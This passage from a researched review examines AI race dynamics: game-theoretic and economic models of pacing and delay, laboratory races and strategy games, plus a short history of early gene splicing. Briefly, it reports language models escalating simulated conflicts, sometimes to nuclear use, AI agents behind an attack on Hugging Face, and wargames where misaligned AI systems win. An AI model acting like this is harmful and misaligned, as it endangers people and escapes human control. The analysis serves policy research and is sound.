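Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, take a more favourable view of openness. They model states racing for a dangerous military technology and vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information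 unless the race is highly decisive. They also point out that a state without this information may overestimate its rival and put too much into capability. Armstrong's race is maximally decisive because the highest score always wins, which may explain much of the difference between the two papers' findings on openness.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Supporters of pacing want time for safety research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes a case in which such research backfires. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random over time, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but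 is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough learns enough to deploy safely.

In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version while its risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back, and below 17% both states deploy at every stage. Suppose researchers reduce the risk from 21% to 16%. Each attempt is now safer, but the states make attempts they would otherwise have avoided, so the total risk of disaster rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are deploying at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

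This result is a reason for caution about partial progress on safety, but it applies least when enmity between states is highest. Those states already deploy dangerous versions, so making the versions safer is more likely to help. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety technique until it removes a substantial part of the risk.

They also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands, and grow more cautious once it catches up. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's older technology is good enough to win. If the laggard is too weak to win with its older technology, the race gets more dangerous as it catches up. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI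 Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

### Would rational states race?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence puts states in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

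If so, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even a controlled system might give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only because it expected its rival to race.

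They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (The printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, but their argument requires this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too. They therefore claim that verification need not be perfect.

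How confident each side must be in the other's restraint depends on the numbers, though. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If China's success would be as bad as a loss of control, America builds. It would prefer to wait only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. This example assumes that a controlled American system is as good as mutual restraint, whereas in the first example even the winner of a race does badly. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore requires the dangers of winning to be large, as well as those of losing control. It also requires governments to believe in these dangers, since a president who thinks the warnings are overblown will act on that belief.

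More recent models differ on whether fear of disaster is enough to prevent a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country has a head start and racing reduces safety, and they vary how much the winner gains. They find that self-interest alone can lead countries to prefer a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if being first brings a large enough advantage, rivals race however terrible the shared disaster would be.

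The two-developer example shows how opinions can divide in this way. L is again 20, but a disaster now counts as a loss of D for each developer instead of zero. Against a careful rival, being careful cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to 5%, and a developer prefers it once D exceeds 14. Against a fast rival, being careful cuts the chance only from 30% to 25%, and a developer prefers it only if D exceeds 236. If a lone fast developer always won, being careful against a fast rival would not reduce the chance at all, and no D would be large enough to justify it. Two developers who trusted each other could still both be careful, but a developer convinced that its rival will race and win regardless has no reason to hold back, however much it fears a disaster.

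### Models in which developers can slow down

Models in which developers choose only between being careful and being fast leave out how they vary their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The race has no finish line or prize. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

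In this model, pacing means advancing capability at the same rate as safety knowledge. If both firms race, capability grows faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard (the rate of disaster when both race) is below this gain in profit growth, racing is worth the risk and pacing breaks down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. If the hazard is above this higher figure, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to pacing out of self-interest. Between the two figures, either outcome is possible and both firms prefer pacing, so this case is again an assurance game.

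One of their examples has a hazard of 0.9 and sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which makes the two figures 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 (in units of its initial profit) if it races. If it slows until its rival catches up, sees that the rival won't slow down, and resumes racing, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than from racing throughout. If the rival responds by pacing, the same formulas give about 0.37, about 7% more. Irving's conditional pause is a bet of this kind, and in this example it raises the firm's expected payoff if the chance of a response is better than roughly one in six. These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real companies.

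Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's model only when it is deployed, the firm can race unseen until then and keep the lead it gains. When the hazard is moderate, firms will keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who reports on internal models could shorten it. In Armstrong's model, knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a developer to cut corners. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so the prospect of a rival noticing cannot deter them.

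In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can expect its rival to respond in time if it stops first. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 periods, even though racing brings disaster after one period on average. So even very slow monitoring can be enough to prevent this outcome when each firm is sure that the other is rational.

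A more serious problem arises if each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less harmful to wait and see whether the other stops. When each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational, they can still stop together if the average delay in the news is somewhat more than 2.3 periods. Between 2.3 and about 0.6 periods they can't, because each prefers to wait for confirmation. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a fixed date.

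### What happens without the usual assumptions

Most of these models assume one winner, safety that costs speed, and a disaster shared by everyone in the race.

A single winner makes racing more attractive, but developers can race without one. In Armstrong's model, the danger falls as enmity falls, because teams mind less if a rival wins. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, no firm ever wins outright, but firms still race when the hazard is low because the leader earns more at every moment. Today's developers share a market much as those firms do. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance think this market will turn into a race for one prize, so disagreement about the models is partly disagreement about what AI will become.

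How much safety slows a developer matters more. The two-developer example with L = 20 is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer that is fast while its rival is careful wins at least 75% of the time. If speed gave no advantage, a developer would do better by being careful, whether its rival was careful (a payoff of 57 rather than 44.5) or fast (54.5 rather than 42). In a race to the top, being careful would even make a developer more likely to win. Armstrong's formula rules this out because it subtracts every precaution from a team's score.

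In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared disaster. In their baseline model, safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while only unsafe ones risk a setback. They also distinguish races with a near finish from those with a distant one. Under these assumptions, a safety rule helps only at intermediate levels of risk, where the prize gives each developer a reason to take a risk that leaves them all worse off. If the risk is small, everyone may gain from faster progress, and the rule only adds cost and delay. If the risk is large, developers are careful even without a rule because they would suffer the setback themselves. Stafford and his co-authors found that their own results on safer technology and frustrated laggards still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

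The harm may also fall mainly on people outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms lose in a disaster, so a hazard low enough for both firms to race may still be far too high for the public. Suppose the developers in the two-developer example lose nothing in a disaster. With L = 20, a lone fast developer gets 84 and two careful ones get 60 each. Raising L to 60 no longer makes care the better choice, because the figures become 92 and 80. Speed remains better until the loser gets as much as the winner. Sharing the gains encourages care only if developers would lose those gains in a disaster. Developers have a reason to prevent harms to outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, only if customers, courts or regulators penalize them.

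## Economic models of the cost of delay

The public would suffer most of the harm from an AI disaster, but it would also get most of the benefits that a slowdown postpones. Several economists and philosophers have therefore asked what a single decision-maker who cared about the public and had no rivals should do. Some compare building advanced AI now with never building it, and others compare building it now with building it later. The two comparisons can lead to very different conclusions.

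### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.73% of the world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, but might also kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Each percentage point by which the delay reduced the chance of extinction would save an average of 82 million people, or 1% of the population. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points.

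This assumes that the AI would probably have worked. If AI built today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the people who die during the delay would have had only a 50% chance of being saved by it. Reducing the risk by about 0.37 percentage points would then be enough to justify the delay.

If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives and break even at 0.07 points. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower the figure further, because the people saved from disease would mostly be old, whereas extinction would kill the young too. (This doesn't hold if AI also reversed ageing, since the old would then gain as many years as the young.)

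Counting future generations also lowers the break-even figure, because they would lose everything to extinction but very little to a year's delay. If their lives together count as much as those of everyone alive today, the figure halves to about 0.37 points. If they count ten times as much, it falls to about 0.07.

The effect of a year's delay on safety matters at least as much. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and a year of extra research removes a hundredth of it, or 0.1 percentage points. This saves about 8 million present lives on average. The delay then does more harm than good if AI would have prevented nearly all deaths that year and only present people count. It does slightly more good than harm if AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, or if future generations count for ten times as much as the present one. If the year adds no safety, delay does more harm than good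 however many future people count.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) adds economic growth to the comparison. In his first model, people's consumption grows by 10% for each year that they use advanced AI, and each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up". People should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold found by dividing the growth rate by the risk. In the United States, that ratio is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

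How quickly the value of a year of life rises, measured in years' consumption, depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, so people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ = 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, and consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all at either value of γ, because the threshold falls from 10 years' consumption to 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

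In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

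When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk because they give people more time near the ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People could then accept a 25% chance of losing that future even if they got no richer, and growth raises the acceptable risk to 29%.

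In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. The model's only alternative is to do without the AI forever, so every later generation would miss out on the longer lives.

Under Jones's formulas, people should accept much less risk if they can wait. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, they should accept a 29% risk if the alternative is never to have the AI. But if the risk is 10% today and waiting a year would lower it to 9.5%, they should wait. The 29% figure is therefore no argument against a delay that makes AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before applying calculations like his. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. In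 August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected his table of optimal pauses, and that the corrected code makes a pause worthwhile in some cases.

### How much safety is worth

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

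In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Money could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. All these results count only people alive now.

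A slowdown is another way to make AI safer, but it reduces economic output. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His results suggest that people should be willing to give up a lot for safer AI, but they don't show that delay is the best way to get it. More money may help most where research lacks staff or computers, and more time may help most where people, such as auditors, need practice.

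### Waiting in order to learn

Delay may also be worth its cost because it lets people find out whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that switched can't go back.

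In one model, people initially put the chance that the technology will prove harmful at 20%, and any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best policy in the model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

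In this model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly only if the damage it could do is greater than what it produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

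In this model, people learn about the technology's harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. The Hugging Face incident is an example, since the agents responsible were still being tested. But if some harms appear only when the technology is used, holding it back teaches people nothing about them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying it in a few sectors might then be worthwhile, but they leave this to future work.

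Their model is about adoption, so it applies more directly to delaying a release than to delaying training. In the model, companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage, and a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

### When speed lowers the total risk

If a period of danger is temporary, getting through it faster can make people safer. Jones writes that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on reducing them. It may then be best to speed up growth.

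Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger lasts until incomes double and that the chance of extinction is 1% a year until then. If incomes grow by 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years and the total risk is about 30%. If they grow by 4%, doubling takes about 18 years and the total risk is about 16%. Even if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total would be only about 23%.

The argument for hurrying works for dangers that people face every year until something changes, such as living with nuclear weapons. It works less well for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. People have to take that step once, however fast they approach it, and hurrying leaves less time to prepare. Supporters of hurrying can still reply that superintelligence would protect people from the other dangers.

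Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two kinds of danger against each other. In the model, people should stop waiting once another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by less than the risk that other dangers pose over that year. This is the same break-even rule, with threats to humanity's survival in place of ordinary deaths. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept an even higher risk.

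### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below about 33%.

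Like Jones's 29%, these limits apply only if the alternative is never to build it. Bostrom goes on to let people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for the simplest version of the model:

| Reduction in risk each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
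| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because people don't need to wait long if it improves very fast and gain little by waiting if it improves very slowly.

The table makes waiting look worse than it is, because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, over three times the real rate of 0.73%. The world's population is young, and most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real rate, the model's best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to almost 12 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it would still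 be years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using the system widely. This resembles Amodei's reason for not slowing down in 2023, but Bostrom puts the pause later, when it may be hardest to maintain. To pause, a developer with a finished superintelligence would need either rivals who also waited or a lead as long as the pause. If developers can test the system, Bostrom finds that they do better to decide when to deploy it based on the results than to set a date in advance. He adds that testing is useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

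Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, sick or poor would make the best launch date earlier, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early and discrediting a later one, pushing the work into military programmes, or hardening into a permanent ban.

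In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who wants a halt, calls the position of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent". He is 58, old enough to gain from an early cure for ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The critic also said that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom replied that he endorses the paper's perspective only as one part of a more complicated view.

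The critic's second point is a problem even for someone who counts only present people. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want an early cure for their grandparents. But many people also want humanity to continue after them, and no opposite wish cancels that one. If present people's wishes count, then future generations partly count too, and people should wait longer.

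### How much risk a year of delay removes

None of these models measures how much risk a year of delay removes. Jones leaves safety gains from delay out of *The A.I. Dilemma* and assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending in his later paper. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a speed of learning. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year. A more recent paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines: Pacing AI under Uncertain Safety Productivity* (2026), names this uncertainty in its subtitle. Nobody can observe the chance of extinction directly, so evidence about how much delay reduces it will always be indirect.

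Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much each year of delay would reduce the risk. If the risk were 10% and two extra years halved it, as Amodei might hope, each year would remove an average of 2.5 percentage points. That is more than three times the 0.73 points needed for the delay to break even in present lives if AI would prevent nearly all deaths. If halving the risk took 50 years, each year would remove only 0.1 points, and the delay would lose more present lives than it saved.

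A long delay may still be worthwhile even if its early years achieve little. Researchers might make little progress for ten years and then solve most of the problem, so the delay as a whole could be justified even if none of the early years would be on its own. At the present death rate, about 15% of the people alive today would die during a 20-year delay. Even counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 80% to 10%, but not if it lowered the risk from 10% to 1%.

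## Experiments and strategy games

Game theory predicts how ideal players would race. To find out what real people do, economists pay volunteers to compete in experimental races, and policy researchers run strategy games in which officials and experts play the roles of governments and companies.

### Patent races in the laboratory

In a patent race, rivals spend money on research and the winner takes the prize. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people in Montreal each played ten such races in pairs. Players raced to 16 points of knowledge. In each round, a player chose no, low or high effort, which earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and each player gained an extra point if both made an effort. The prize was worth 5 Canadian dollars, and a round of high effort cost 20 cents.

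In equilibrium, tied players both choose high effort to the end. A player who is more than a point behind gives up, and the leader then finishes with low effort. Tied races are therefore wasteful. Two players who start from zero earn a total of 10.4 units in equilibrium, but could earn 16.8 by coordinating.

The participants roughly followed this pattern. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Average effort, on the scale from 0 to 2, was about 1.7 for tied players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. The main departure was that some followers kept spending in races they should have abandoned, so unequal races wasted money too.

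Earlier experiments gave less consistent results. *Racing with uncertainty*, Daniel Zizzo's 2002 test of another patent-race model, found that leaders spent no more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie summarise an experiment by Aghion and co-authors in which stronger competition made tied firms spend more on research and lagging firms spend less.

No player in these races could cause a disaster. The results suggest that people often try hardest when a race is close, but spending more on research is different from spending less on safety.

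### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bears more directly on the dispute about AI. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, the two players in a pair each chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also gave a larger immediate reward. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points, which were shared if there was a tie.

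Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, in which the player lost all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The two predictions that the experimenters had registered in advance both failed. Players with a 90% maximum chose Unsafe as often as those with a 60% maximum, and a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict what they did. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the experimenters added later. (One figure caption states the opposite, but the signs of the test results and the rest of the paper agree on this.)

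The payoffs may explain why the difference between 60% and 90% mattered so little. These are a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, worked out from the rules:

| Rounds in which the player chooses Unsafe | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, though real developers can seldom win everything by such a small margin. Even in the 90% group, that round brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so the incentive to play Unsafe once was almost the same in both groups.

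The positive findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players may have been defending themselves, or some pairs may have been more reckless throughout. In a statistical model that allows for such differences between pairs, the estimated effect is less than half as large and could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

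The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

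The rules also made Unsafe a low-risk choice for anyone who was losing, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Armstrong's model makes a similar assumption. In reality, a careless developer in third place could do a lot of damage.

Fernández Domingos and Han added a computer simulation in which players copy successful strategies. It reproduces the differences between the groups, but it fits best when success barely affects which strategies spread, so it adds little to the evidence. Han had earlier co-written the race model in *To regulate or not* and received funding for this research from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. To their credit, the experimenters report the failed predictions prominently.

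### Shared disasters and agreements

Players in that experiment could ruin only themselves. The best-known experiments on shared disasters come from climate change research and do not involve a race. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published one in 2008, in which students in groups of six received €40 each and had ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund ended below €120, there was a known probability that everyone in the group would lose whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

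The failures at 90% risk are the most worrying. If everyone paid a fair share, each player was certain to keep €20, but if nobody paid, each could expect to keep only €4 on average. Like developers in an assurance game, players did best by contributing if they could count on the others to contribute, yet half of the groups failed. When Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues let players in a similar game announce what they intended to pay, more groups succeeded, though the announcements weren't binding. Unequal starting wealth made failure more likely.

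Sanctions also increase cooperation in many group experiments. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that players will pay to punish people who contribute too little, and that contributions rise when such punishment is allowed. But sanctions only work if the offender can still be punished afterwards, which may not be possible if a developer or state has won a decisive lead.

Agreements between racers may also weaken as the finish approaches. In a patent-race experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie describe, players could do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the end of the race. If AI developers behaved the same way, an agreement on pacing would be weakest when the most dangerous systems were close to being built.

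*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports an experiment in which three players invested in a contest, some of them after seeing what others had invested. In theory, the first movers should invest so heavily that the others give way. In the experiment, later players responded to large investments with large ones, and first movers learned to hold back. Total investment fell as players saw more of each other's choices, although the theory predicted a rise. Disclosure may therefore reduce investment in a race between AI developers, but a developer that builds a big lead to discourage its rivals may provoke them instead.

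### Strategy games with officials and experts

Laboratory experiments on races leave out most of what governments and companies can do, such as spying, making threats or signing treaties. Strategy games include more of these actions, but their outcomes depend more on the judgement of the people who design and run them.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. A group of academics has been developing it since 2019, and players sit around a table with cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international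 cooperation. Teams often made international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

Axios overstates the findings when it writes that the project "validates" growing alarm about runaway competition. The designers built the game to simulate a race, so it can't show whether real developers would choose one. Several of the paper's authors helped design the game. Their evidence is what facilitators remember, and no comparison group played under different rules. The pattern in the agreements is more informative because teams could choose whether to make them, although the facilitators' rulings may have affected how long they lasted.

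The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each exercise begins with an acute crisis for America's security or economy, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In the four runs that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on security.

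Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The two-hour sessions took more than 1,400 player hours in total, which implies about 13 players in each. RAND has since run hundreds of these exercises, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, and presents them mainly as a way to prepare decision-makers. The exercises can show what officials would want to know in a crisis and which plans they lack. But the scenario's writers decide that there is a crisis, and when all the players advise one government, the exercise can't show how a rival would respond.

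The AI Futures Project runs exercises that last six hours or more and include rivals. Players represent the American and Chinese governments, developers, Europe and AI safety researchers. Another person plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a set that includes misaligned ones. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

One player described two games. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, the other players behaved as the designers expect, and the AI systems won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

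This suggests that a pause depends on which government wants it, but two games are very little evidence. A game master also has to judge how much leverage each country has, and another player complained that the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings on creative strategies. The exercises can't be used to estimate how likely a loss of control is, because the designers choose how often the AI systems have misaligned goals.

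### Language models as players

Some researchers have had language models play the states. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a simulation in 2024 in which copies of one model governed eight fictional countries in each run. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Games played by language models are weak evidence of how human governments would behave. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular choices. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, although a committed pacifist would surely change the argument in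 a real team.

Researchers can repeat such a simulation thousands of times at little cost, but they are then measuring the tendencies of one model rather than observing thousands of people. The model was also trained on much of what people have written about arms races and may repeat what those writers expect states to do. The simulations are better evidence of how AI systems behave than of how states do, which matters if governments or developers take strategic advice from AI. Even for that purpose, researchers would have to repeat the simulations with current models.

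### Results from more than one design

People tend to match a rival's behavior. Later players did so in the sequential contests, and the AI race experiment is weaker evidence of the same tendency. This supports the fear that one developer's carelessness spreads to others. It also gives some support to Irving's conditional pause, because if one developer slows down, its rivals may too.

Players also cooperate in several designs, including Silipo's patent races, the climate games and Intelligence Rising. They reach agreements or common targets often enough to show that racing is not inevitable, but they also often fail to, even when everyone would gain. Inequality between the players made cooperation harder in both Silipo's races and Tavoni's game, which is a bad sign for agreements between a leading country and one trying to catch up.

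The low stakes in these studies limit how much anyone can infer about real companies. Kassab and Xie's participants earned about 29 Canadian dollars for two hours, and the experts in strategy games had nothing to lose. The head of an AI company might be more careful than these players, because a real disaster would be terrible, or less careful, because the prize is so large. Company heads also answer to staff, investors and regulators, whereas the laboratory players decided alone.

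## Earlier technologies developed under competition

Scientists, companies and governments have competed to develop dangerous technologies before, with far more at stake than participants in an experiment, and they have sometimes held back. No earlier technology closely resembles AI, but the history of these technologies shows who respected limits, who cheated, and how long the cheating took to detect.

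### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Laboratories at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were among the first to make this recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg in alarm, and she gave up the experiment.

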